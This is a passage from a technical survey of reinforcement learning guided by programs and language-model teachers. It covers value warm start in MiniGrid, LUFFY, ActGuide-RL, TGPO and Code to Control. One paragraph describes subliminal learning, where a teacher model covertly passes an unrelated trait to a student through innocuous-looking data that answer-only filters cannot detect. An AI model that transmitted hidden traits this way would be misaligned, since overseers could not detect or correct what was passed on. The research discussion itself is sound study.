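However, method 2 also discards the program's correct choices. At B, the learner from method 1 goes straight to the goal, while the learner from method 2 has to find the way again. It may even start out favoring an arbitrary action, because common software breaks exact ties by taking the first action on the list, which in MiniGrid is "turn left". Until the network's first update, after 20,000 steps, up to half of the agent's actions may be left turns.

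Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a result that explains what this starting point does. For Q-learning with a table of values, adding $V(s)$ to the starting value of every action in state $s$ has exactly the same effect as paying the learner a bonus of

$$\gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

for each move from $s$ to $s'$. In the example, the bonus is 0.09 for going forward, 0 for going left and −0.08 for walking into the wall. One reward at the end thus becomes a hint at every step, and earlier work had shown that a bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, where an update for one view also changes the values of others.

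Wiewiora also warns that if the starting values are below the true ones, a learner may take exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time. Values taken from a flawed clone are always lower than the best policy's, so value warm start probably depends on the program's advice during practice to get the learner to the goal.

### Breaking one or two of eight sub-skills

Kadkol and Wong tested value warm start on UnlockPickup, using a program written by Claude that solves the task optimally when given the full state. The program has eight rules, one for each sub-skill: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, open it, go to a place to drop the key, drop it, go to the box, and pick up the box. Claude could use ready-made functions such as "go to", which handle navigation, so it contributed only the rules' conditions and their order.

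The experiment replaces one or two of five sub-skills with random actions. The five are going to the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it and going to the box. The other three sub-skills in the program always stay intact. Replacing one sub-skill gives five damaged programs, and replacing two gives ten more. Each result is an average over five seeds.

The returns need some interpretation. As Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup* page explains, a failed attempt earns 0 and a successful one earns

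$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}.$$

With MiniGrid's default limit of 288 steps for this task, a return of 0.9 means the agent finished in about 32 steps. An average of 0.2 could mean the agent always succeeds just before the limit, or that it finishes quickly in two of every nine attempts and fails in the rest.

The unaided learner stayed near zero throughout. The table gives the results for the four single-skill variants that the paper discusses individually.

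| Sub-skill replaced by random actions | Return of the damaged program alone | Learner with value warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | about 0.88 | close to 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | close to 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Going to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Going to the box | about 0.2 | similar only near the end, at 2 million steps |

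Two of these variants are barely damaged. An agent in front of the door that picks at random among seven actions opens it after seven tries on average. About two of those tries are turns that the intact "go to the door" rule has to undo, so opening the door takes about nine steps instead of one. Eight extra steps out of 288 lower the return by only 0.025.

Searching for the box at random is much worse because the agent has to cross a room rather than just happen on the right action. The box also comes last, so if the clone rarely reaches it, few episodes give any reward, and the values of all the earlier situations are low too. A program with a poor start but a reliable finish would still yield good values for the later stages, and the learner could work backwards from those. Even so, the learners overtook the program whether its walk to the door or its walk to the box was random.

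With two damaged sub-skills, most learners reached a high return after 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest learner, whose program moved at random when going to the door and to the box, levelled off at around 0.6, with large differences between seeds. That average could come from three runs at 0.9 and two at 0.15, or from five mediocre runs.

### The collapse after copying

Kadkol and Wong also ran method 1 with the same damaged programs. Returns started high, fell to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps, and then recovered. By 2 million steps, learners whose programs had one damaged sub-skill had reached only 0.4 to 0.7. Most of those with two ended in a similar range, but the one whose program picked up the key and searched for the box at random reached about 0.2. With value warm start, returns began near zero and rose without a collapse.

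Both methods get the same share of advised actions during practice, so that advice alone can't explain Method 1's high start. Its network must have learned something useful from the recordings. This is a little surprising, because Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* that Q-learning failed completely when trained only on driving demonstrations. The cause was again the arbitrary values of untried actions. In MiniGrid these values probably start near zero, so the recorded actions may still stand out, as in the table above.

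Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to practice overwriting the copied behaviour before the learner finds a way to make up for the damaged sub-skill. This can't be the whole explanation, because learners whose programs were barely damaged had almost nothing to make up for and still collapsed, though they started highest and took longest to decline.

Privileged information may be part of the cause, since the damaged programs read the full state and the agent sees only part of it. Method 1 did not collapse on UnlockPickup when the demonstrations came from the three handwritten programs, which used only the agent's view. Two situations can look identical to the agent while the key is behind it to the left in one and to the right in the other. A program that reads the full state turns the correct way each time, so the network gets contradictory examples for the same view. Method 2 handles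 this better because it measures what the clone achieves with the limited view.

Part of the fall may also come from the advice fading and exposing a network that was weak all along. The program's share of the actions reaches its minimum at step 400,000 of two million, just before the low point begins, and the curves show returns from training episodes, in which the program still chooses some of the actions. Testing the network by itself at regular intervals would show whether this is so.

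Method 1 also keeps only the successful episodes. If a program succeeds in one attempt out of five, the network trains on data in which every attempt succeeds, so it starts out overestimating the value of the situations along the way, and practice then has to lower those estimates.

Other pretrained learners suffer a similar setback for a different reason. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that pretrain pessimistically, so their values end up far below the true returns. Suppose the pretrained policy's action is really worth 0.9 but the network rates it at 0.2. Once practice begins, a poor action that returns 0.5 looks like an improvement, and the policy drifts towards it until the values are back on the right scale. *Cal-QL* prevents this by not letting the pessimism push a value below the return that a reference policy achieved. Value warm start has a similar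 safeguard, because its starting values are returns that the clone obtained.

Zhou and colleagues, whose study of discarding pretraining data was mentioned with LORO, distinguish unlearning, a drop at the start of practice that the learner may recover from, from forgetting, where recovery becomes nearly impossible. Method 1 recovers, so its drop is unlearning. When their learners lost the old data, the error on it grew while the error on new data stayed small, which is a useful diagnostic. Method 1 may also lose its demonstrations. Its buffer holds 100,000 steps, and if new steps replace the oldest ones, as usual, no demonstrations remain after 100,000 steps of practice. Nobody has yet measured the error on the demonstrations after that point.

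Unlike method 1, method 2 drops the action preferences, includes failed episodes, uses full returns, and passes the program through a clone with the learner's view. Method 2 works much better on this task, but because it makes all four changes at once, the experiment can't show that avoiding copied mistakes is the reason.

### Random errors are the mild kind

A sub-skill that consists of random actions is closer to missing advice than to wrong advice. RLang allows a program to leave out a rule, and a learner with $\varepsilon$-exploration would then fill the gap with its own random actions. The damaged programs also never consistently lead the agent away from the goal, and they give perfect advice on at least six of the eight sub-skills.

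Claude's programs failed in a different way. A program that always loops in front of the door never gets through it, no matter how many episodes it plays. If its clone never gets through either, all the returns are zero, so $V$ is zero everywhere and the learner starts with no information. Random actions are less likely to cause this, because they sometimes succeed. The clone might occasionally escape a loop, because its training rewards it for keeping some randomness, but the experiments don't test this.

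The worst handwritten program comes closest to giving consistently wrong advice, because it may try the door before fetching the key. It was also the case where learning almost failed, with a return of about 0.1 on UnlockPickup. Kadkol and Wong ran it only with method 1, so we don't know whether value warm start would have prevented this.

Gao and colleagues ran a harsher test in 2018. They recorded demonstrations from a trained driving agent in a racing game, forcing it to take its lowest-rated action at 30%, 50% or 80% of steps, so each error also affected the situations that followed. Behaviour cloning suffered badly, and the method of Hester and colleagues, which includes an imitation term, suffered less. Gao and colleagues' own method, which learns from the rewards in the demonstrations and has no imitation term, held up well. In a small grid world, they demonstrated the longer of two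 paths to a goal. The learner with the imitation term stayed on that path during practice, while theirs switched to the shorter one.

This supports the idea that agents can learn despite very bad demonstrations if they judge them by reward. However, the racing game gives a reward at every step, so even a bad recording contains information about which moves were bad. In UnlockPickup, an episode with a single persistent error earns exactly as much as one in which the agent never moves.

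Kadkol and Wong suggest robot manipulation as the next step, with a language model writing RLang rules over a robot's existing skills. They expect errors to arise naturally there, for example when the vision system mislabels an object. Consistently mislabeling the same object would test value warm start much better than random actions do.

### Which comparisons are missing

The most important missing run is a learner that gets the program's advice during practice but starts from an untrained network. Every learner that beat the unaided one had both the advice and a warm start. On a task where plain DQN never finds the reward, having a nearly optimal program choose a quarter of the early actions could account for most of the benefit. The collapse of method 1 shows that bad starting values can hurt, but not that good ones work better than untrained ones.

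The unaided learner is also a weak baseline, because it explores by taking occasional random actions, which are very unlikely to complete eight sub-skills in the right order. Researchers have had better methods for such tasks for years. *RIDE* (2020) gives the learner a bonus for actions that change its surroundings. It solved some hard MiniGrid tasks on which other novelty bonuses still hadn't earned any reward after 100 million frames. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024), a language model writes code that measures progress on a task, and the learner gets a bonus for reaching levels of progress it has rarely seen. This needed fewer samples than RND, one of the bonuses in the GuidedSAC comparison, on several MiniGrid tasks, including a maze with keys and obstructed doors. Either method might learn more slowly than value warm start within two million steps, but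 we can't tell from a comparison with plain DQN.

The step count should also include preparation. Value warm start plays 400 episodes of up to 288 steps before practice begins, which adds at most about 115,000 steps, or less than 6% of the training run. This is too little to change the comparison with a learner that makes no progress, but it matters more for the fastest variants, which approach 0.9 within 500,000 steps.

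Kadkol and Wong conclude that a language model's advice can be a cheap alternative to costly human demonstrations, but they didn't collect any human demonstrations, which would be quick to record in this task. A person who finishes in about 32 moves and makes two moves a second could record 200 successful episodes in under an hour. Writing and checking a program with several rounds of corrections might take about as long. But the program can keep advising the learner in any state, whereas a person would have to stay at the keyboard for the other 95,000 moves to do the same.

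## LUFFY and after: when the learner is itself a language model

The learners so far have been small networks that control a robot arm, a vehicle or a character in a grid world. The learner can also be a language model, for example one with seven billion parameters being trained in mathematics. The demonstrator is then usually a larger language model, and each demonstration is a complete written solution.

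*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this training fits the usual reinforcement learning framework. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token. The environment only appends that token, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choices. For a maths question, the reward comes only at the end and is typically 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 150,000, so choosing tokens at random would almost never earn a reward. The model can earn rewards only because it has already been trained on a great deal of mathematical text.

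### Eight attempts at the same question

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. Instead of training a value network to supply the baseline, GRPO has the learner answer the same question several times and uses the group's average reward. In the simplified version used here, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N).$$

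If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25. The right attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so the update makes every token in a right attempt more likely and every token in a wrong attempt less likely. If all eight are wrong, the mean and every advantage are 0, and the learner learns nothing from the question. A learner that solves a question 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups, and one that solves it 1% of the time fails all eight in 92%.

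In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning alone to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of maths problems, grouped by the length of a stronger model's solutions. Training worked on 7,300 problems with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, but the reward collapsed to zero on 25,400 problems with solutions of up to 4,000 tokens.

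Failed groups can't be the whole explanation, because a group without a signal should leave the learner unchanged, and the larger set seems to include the easy problems too. The entropy bonus in their settings may be one cause, since it keeps pushing the model towards randomness even when correctness gives no signal to oppose it.

### One solution from the teacher

The method that Yan and colleagues propose, LUFFY (Learning to reason Under oFF-policY guidance), replaces one of the eight attempts with a solution that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote in advance. They started from 94,000 questions with R1's solutions. After they discarded solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens, 45,000 questions remained. The teacher's solution therefore always has a reward of 1, and it counts towards the group's mean:

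| Learner's correct attempts, out of 7 | Advantage of the teacher's solution | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

The learner can now learn from a group even when all its own attempts fail. As it improves on a question, the teacher's solution has less influence, because that solution's advantage shrinks and the learner's own correct attempts outnumber it. LLM4Teach needed a carefully tuned schedule to fade out its teacher, while in LUFFY the teacher's influence fades automatically, separately for each question.

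### Learning the unlikely tokens

GRPO weights each token by the same ratio as PPO, and the denominator of that ratio should come from the policy that produced the data. A teacher's solutions therefore raise the same problem as LEED's demonstrations. For R1's solutions, the denominator should be R1's probabilities, but these take a lot of computation, and R1 and the learner divide text into tokens differently. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1, as Libardi and colleagues did with their human demonstration, so the weight is the learner's probability $\pi$ of writing the teacher's token.

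With this weight, the update raises the token's logit (the raw score that the network turns into a probability) by an amount proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is largest when the learner gives the token a probability of 50%. The increase is about 25 times smaller for a token with a probability of 1%, although such unexpected tokens may be the steps that the learner doesn't know how to take. In training, the learner quickly became more certain of what it was already inclined to write. It improved faster at first than a learner without a teacher, but then stalled and ended slightly below that learner.

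LUFFY therefore passes the weight through a function that rises steeply and then flattens:

$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + 0.1}.$$

The push becomes $f'(\pi)\,\pi(1-\pi)$, which is greatest for tokens at about 8%. Plain imitation, for comparison, pushes with a strength of $1-\pi$:

| Learner's probability of the teacher's token | Unshaped weight | LUFFY | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
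| 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

A token to which the learner gives a 1% probability now gets a slightly larger update than one at 50%, but still only a twelfth of what imitation would give it. A step with almost no probability hardly changes the learner under LUFFY, whereas imitation pushes hardest there. Accuracy dropped noticeably when Yan and colleagues tried values above or below 0.1 for the constant.

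They also prove that training converges, but the guarantee is weak. The proof covers only the unshaped version, and it shows only that the learner reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which can also be true of a model that can't solve any of the questions.

### What the teacher's solutions add

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Yan and colleagues tested it on six sets of competition-style maths problems and on three tests of other knowledge and reasoning. The scores are average percentages of correct answers:

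| Training | Maths | Other subjects | Hours on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.0 | 15.4 | – |
| Imitation of R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 | 24 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 | 133 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 | not given |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 | 130 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 77 |
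| LUFFY, trained for longer | 50.4 | 61.8 | 130 |

LUFFY's headline gain of 6.4 points in maths is over the best earlier model, which was trained on different data. Over reinforcement learning on the same data, the gain is 4.6 points. Outside maths, LUFFY and reinforcement learning alone score about the same unless LUFFY trains for longer. The clearest difference there is that imitation scores about ten points lower than reinforcement learning alone, and further reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap.

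In the ablations, adding a teacher's solution to the group without any other change gave a maths score of 44.4, about a point below reinforcement learning alone. The shaping function raised this to 47.8. LUFFY reached 50.1 only after Yan and colleagues also removed the usual limit on how far the weights for the learner's own attempts can move, a limit that still appears in their printed objective. The same two changes lowered the score of reinforcement learning without a teacher (to 42.0 with the shaping and 44.9 without the limit), so they help only when the group includes the teacher's solutions.

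The trained models also differed in how much their wording overlapped with R1's solutions. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the imitator scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone 8.8. The imitator's solutions averaged 4,646 tokens, against 2,832 for LUFFY, and its wrong answers were often especially long. When Yan and colleagues made the models choose more randomly and allowed eight tries, LUFFY and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone solved more problems, while the imitator solved fewer.

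One printed sample concerns a regular polygon with 2,006 sides, cut into triangles along its diagonals. A diagonal is odd if it splits the polygon's boundary into two parts that each have an odd number of sides, and the polygon's own sides also count as odd. The task is to find the maximum number of isosceles triangles with two odd sides. The model trained by imitation wrote more than 8,000 tokens and ended by repeating fragments of the word "diagonal". The output of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone described the problem as well known and gave the answer 501. LUFFY's model gave the right answer, 1,003, but its solution included the false claim that each such triangle uses one odd diagonal and one side of the polygon. The two odd sides always have the same length, so they are either both diagonals or both sides of the polygon. The reward and the filter on R1's solutions both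 check only the final answer, so faulty reasoning can get through both.

LUFFY beat imitation and reinforcement learning alone on three other learners too:

| Learner | Imitation | Reinforcement learning alone | LUFFY | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | 29.0 | 35.2 | 40.7 | 34.4 (the starting model) |
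| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 17.1 |

Yan and colleagues present Llama as a case where their method succeeds and ordinary reinforcement learning fails, but their Llama model scored below the version Meta had already released. It was also trained on the easier problem set. Their significance test resamples the test results, so it doesn't measure how much the results of a second training run would differ.

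Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, later trained the same Qwen learner with LUFFY, using solutions from a different reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. LUFFY scored 44.4 in maths against 43.4 for reinforcement learning alone, and 56.4 against 52.1 in other subjects. Compared with the original results, the gain was much smaller in maths and much larger in other subjects. The new teacher may be part of the reason. It scores 68.6 in maths when it can write at length but only 46.0 within 8,192 tokens, so a learner with the same limit has little to gain by copying it. Liu and colleagues also warn that LUFFY's training reward overstates how well the learner is doing, because every group of solutions includes one known to be right. If the reward curve counts that solution, a learner that solves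 40% of the questions by itself would show a reward of 47.5%.

### Helping only after the learner fails

LUFFY puts a teacher's solution into every group, even when the learner already succeeds. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it is better to add a demonstration only when the whole group fails. In their method, GOLF, the learner produces its own demonstrations. It reads its failed attempts and another model's criticism of them, then tries again. If the whole group failed, a successful retry replaces one of the failed attempts. This worked 27% better than adding the best retry to every group. With Qwen3-8B as the learner, GOLF solved 58.5% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, against 55.1% for plain GRPO. For maths, the critic sees the correct answer, so its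 criticism is a strong form of help.

*Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, language models that act step by step using tools. The agent answers questions by searching the web and opening pages, and another language model judges the final answer against a reference. Each demonstration lists the actions without the reasoning behind them. Such lists are plentiful because records of computer use show what people did but not why.

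Their method, ActGuide-RL, handles each task as follows:

1. The learner makes a group of attempts without help. If any succeeds, no help follows.
2. If all of them fail, a program adds the first $k$ actions of the reference list to the learner's prompt, as a suggested plan, and the learner tries again.
3. A binary search finds the smallest $k$ that produces a success. With eight reference actions, it could try four, then two, then three.
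4. The learner trains on the attempts as if it had made them without the plan.

Ji and colleagues call the failure in step 1 structural and say larger groups can't fix it. This is true only of tasks the learner practically never solves. If the learner succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of 69 attempts would include at least one success about half the time.

To find where the learner got stuck, the researchers had it take over without the plan at various points in an attempt made with the plan. On hard tasks, all 32 continuations failed when the learner took over before the end of a particular stretch of steps, but some succeeded when it took over later. The plan also changed the learner's probabilities most in that stretch. The learner therefore needed help with only a few steps.

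Step 4 needs the usual correction, and its denominator is known because the learner wrote the attempt itself. A token with a probability of 0.8 with the plan in the prompt and 0.02 without it gets a weight of $0.02/0.8 = 0.025$, so it contributes very little to the learner's update. Longer plans make such extreme ratios more common, and the measured spread of the ratios grew with plan length. This is the practical reason for giving as little help as possible, which also lets Ji and colleagues do without LUFFY's shaping function.

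The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly on three tests of web research:

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| ActGuide-RL | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| ActGuide-RL without the search for the smallest $k$ | 27.2 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| ActGuide-RL without the rule to help only after failure | 24.3 | 23.8 | 19.0 |
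| Imitation of a stronger agent, then reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 |

Without the rule to help only after failure, the demonstrations brought no gain on GAIA and almost none on XBench. But the scores are noisy. The GAIA percentages are based on 103 questions, so ActGuide-RL's lead there is eleven questions. When Ji and colleagues inserted irrelevant actions into the lists at a rate of 10%, the GAIA score rose to 39.8, which suggests that differences of about four points can be chance. At 20%, it fell to 29.1. Irrelevant actions, like the random sub-skills that Kadkol and Wong used, are a mild kind of damage. Ji and colleagues did not test lists that lead the wrong way.

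### How closely teaching should follow the learner

Like any recorded demonstration, a teacher's written solution doesn't cover the learner's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues propose TGPO, in which the learner writes every solution itself. At each token, the teacher predicts the token it would write next, and an extra loss trains the learner towards that choice. This is DAgger applied token by token. The weight of the extra loss falls to zero by step 200, which worked better than keeping it constant or reducing it more slowly. TGPO scored 45.6 in maths, 1.2 points above LUFFY in the same rerun. However, TGPO's teacher has to run throughout training, while LUFFY can use solutions from a public data set.

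The form of the teacher's feedback also matters. Several older methods lower the learner's probability for any token to which the teacher assigns low probability, which discourages that token without indicating a better one. Such training was stable when the teacher came from the learner's own model family. With the Qwen3 teacher, however, one of these methods scored 25.7 in maths, far below reinforcement learning without a teacher.

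An agent's attempt has more structure than a maths solution because tool results or other observations arrive between its actions. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, argue that this creates two separate choices: who produced the history before the current action, and who wrote the beginning of that action. Whatever the choices, the learner (the "student") is trained without reward to copy the teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also receives written advice about the task, so it is better informed but no larger.

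They trained Qwen3-14B and two other models on four sets of tasks. The success rates for Qwen3-14B were:

| Who produced the history | Who wrote the current action | Questions using tools | Office work | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 84.9 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| Student | Teacher | 85.2 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Teacher | Student | 84.3 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
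| Student | Student | 79.1 | 70.9 | 67.8 | 67.9 |

Across all three models, combining the student's history with the teacher's action was best in 10 of 12 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. Using the student's history and having the teacher finish an action the student had begun was worst in all 12, usually by a larger margin. In the student's histories, 83% to 85% of the sampled moments contained an earlier, uncorrected mistake, against 14% to 19% in the teacher's, so the student's histories give the teacher many more chances to demonstrate a recovery. But the teacher often can't recover from an action that the student has begun badly. With Qwen3-8B, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% when the teacher wrote the whole action to 56% when the student had written the reasoning and half of the command.

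Training on the student's own actions was still useful as part of a mixture. With Qwen3-14B, equal amounts of all four kinds of data gave success rates 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than the best single kind. Purely teacher-made data sped up learning when most of it came early, and purely student-made data raised the final result when most of it came late, which is the order DAgger follows.

These results seem to conflict with TGPO, which follows the learner at every token and works well. But a maths solution is a single long text with no separate actions for the teacher to take over, and TGPO also uses a reward to correct the learner. Gao and colleagues used neither a single-text task nor a reward, so it is unclear whether TGPO would do better if the teacher sometimes wrote a whole step.

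### Choosing a teacher for a small learner

In LORO, a larger language model was not clearly a better demonstrator. When the learner is itself a language model, a stronger demonstrator may also fail to help, because a small learner may be unable to follow its reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), larger students learned well from a 72-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, but smaller ones did not and could learn better from a three-billion-parameter teacher. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) suggests a similar limit for students with up to about three billion parameters.

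A teacher model's size alone doesn't predict how well its student will learn. According to *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. But a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter student. Students also often did worse when they learned from unfamiliar reasoning styles from distant model families. The study found no simple rule for matching teachers to students.

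*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) has the cleanest comparison of how a teacher's style affects its student. The two teachers, both versions of Qwen3-8B, had almost the same accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%), but one had learned to write much shorter solutions. The student of the wordier teacher reached 58.96%, and the student of the terser one reached 56.88%, probably because the terse solutions left out intermediate steps that the student still needed.

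*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that the difficulty of copying a strong model is often outweighed, largely because a stronger teacher yields more usable training data. It recommends first checking that learning from a teacher improves the student at all, then choosing the stronger teacher if the candidates differ substantially. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) instead trains the teacher to write in a way that suits the student. It uses reinforcement learning because standard copying methods destroyed the teacher's reasoning ability.

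Most of these comparisons used imitation, which trains the student to copy every token. LUFFY may be less sensitive to a poor match between teacher and student because it gives almost no weight to tokens that the student assigns almost no probability. An unsuitable solution would therefore mostly be wasted rather than copied. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, since they used only R1 as the teacher.

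A teacher's text can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a model instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers that never mention cats. Another model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. The effect was found in supervised fine-tuning, where the student copies the text directly, and it depends on teacher and student sharing a base model. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. LUFFY's teacher, R1, does not share a base model with its Qwen and Llama learners. Gao and colleagues' teacher and student do share one, because they start as the same model, and their training used LoRA. A filter that checks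 only final answers, like LUFFY's, could not detect such a trait.

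## Code to Control and HuGo: when the program itself is the final policy

In LUFFY, as in the earlier cases, the demonstrator's output trains a learner. If the demonstrator writes a program, one can instead run the program directly and train nothing. The evidence so far on whether this is enough is mixed. GuidedSAC's coder sometimes wrote an optimal program on its first attempt, but RLingua's learners surpassed their programs on household tasks. Two papers from September 2026 run the program directly, one in video games and simulated bodies and the other on a humanoid robot.

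### Revising a game program

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write controllers for six Atari games and Flappy Bird. Software first turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. The method then works as follows:

1. Claude receives the object list, the possible actions and a general mission statement, but no rules and no demonstration. It writes a Python function that picks an action from the current state.
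2. The function plays one episode.
3. Claude receives the function, its trajectory and its return, and writes a revised function.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until 20 episodes are over. The function with the best episode becomes the final controller.

In Pong, an early function moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. In the trajectory, the paddle arrived late. Claude's revision aims for the ball's predicted position five steps ahead and stops within 4 pixels of it. If the ball is falling by 3 pixels per step, for example, the paddle heads for a point 15 pixels below it. In the next episode, the score rose from −8 to 18, out of a possible 21.

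In 72% of the 360 Atari episodes, Claude's function scored below the best one already found in that run, and in 28% the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous episode. Claude always revises the latest function, even if an earlier one was better, so the method has to store the best one separately.

The final programs outscored PPO trained for 100,000 steps on all six games. Against PPO trained for 20 million steps, they scored higher on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Finding the Pong program took 25,312 steps, but this count stops at the best episode, which can't be identified until all 20 are over. At the same rate, the whole run would take 70,000 to 85,000 steps, still less than 0.5% of PPO's 20 million. The reported scores come from the single best episode of each run, so they include some luck. Scoring the chosen program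 on new episodes would have removed that luck.

A language model's training text covers Atari games, while PPO starts with no knowledge of them. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested a similar method, PromptPO, and found that it had reproduced a maze layout from public documentation. They switched to a new maze and added five randomly generated grids with squares whose effects the prompt didn't explain. PromptPO matched reinforcement learning on all five with far fewer steps, because its programs ran a standard planning algorithm on the map, so memorised solutions can't fully explain its performance. However, on two of the grids, neither method found that the large reward required visiting two special squares in order. PromptPO succeeded once the prompt mentioned this rule.

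In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) had OpenAI's Codex agent write programs to play all 57 standard Atari games. On a scale where 1 is human level, the programs that read the raw image had a median score of 0.32 after about a million steps, well above PPO. By about 10 million steps, two versions of PPO had overtaken them, scoring about 0.9 to the programs' 0.81.

Ahmed and colleagues also changed the physics of Flappy Bird after the programs were finished. All three programs survived the full 20,000-step test under stronger gravity, added drag and a narrower gap. Unchanged programs failed in five other cases, and refitting only the numbers in their code restored full survival in three. Reversed gravity remained unsolved because it requires different rules.

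### Letting a search choose the numbers

Language models are bad at choosing the precise forces needed at every joint to move a simulated body. PromptPO's programs did worse than reinforcement learning on four of six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where the actions are joint torques. They did well on robot-arm tasks where the actions are hand movements, which are easier to reason about in words.

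Ahmed and colleagues therefore divide the work. Claude Opus 4.8 sees 40 steps of random movement and writes 14 features, quantities that may be useful for control, such as the body's tilt, its forward speed and a sine wave that keeps time. The action is

$$a = \text{clip}\left(W\,\hat\phi(o,t)\right),$$

where $\hat\phi$ holds the features for observation $o$ at step $t$, rescaled to a similar size, and the clip keeps the result within the motors' limits. $W$ has one weight for each pair of feature and motor, which makes 84 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. If tilt is 0.5 with a weight of −1.2 and speed is 0.8 with a weight of 0.5, the two together contribute $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$ to that motor's torque.

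Augmented random search fits the weights without gradients. It changes all the weights slightly at random, compares the returns of whole episodes and moves the weights towards the changes that did better. Claude writes six sets of features without seeing how the earlier ones performed, and the method keeps the best fitted controller.

The runner covered 212 metres in 1,000 steps. Some of the other bodies got most of their return from staying upright. The one-legged hopper moved 1.5 metres, and the humanoid drifted 0.4 metres backwards.

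The MuJoCo experiments compare these controllers with planning methods and with published results for CQL, which learns from stored data. They include no method that learns by acting in the environment, and Ahmed and colleagues say they make no matched comparison of steps. For a rough comparison, *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes returns of about 6,000 on Ant, a four-legged body, and nearly 12,000 on HalfCheetah as typical of deep reinforcement learning. Code to Control reached 1,004 and 3,959, though the task versions may differ. Codex's programs reached the higher figures, but only by using a copy of the simulator to try dozens of short futures at every step.

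The paper also lacks a run of the same search on raw observations, without Claude's features. Earlier work cited by Ahmed and colleagues found random search competitive with reinforcement learning on these locomotion tasks, so it's unclear how much the features add. The search is also a form of trial-and-error learning from reward, so this half of the paper still has a learning stage, though the learning is limited to a small table of weights.

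### HuGo: ten commands for a humanoid

In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 writes a program that controls the Unitree G1 humanoid without setting joint torques. At each step, the program outputs ten numbers: three for walking and turning, three for the position of each hand, and one for body height. A neural network, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns these commands into joint movements.

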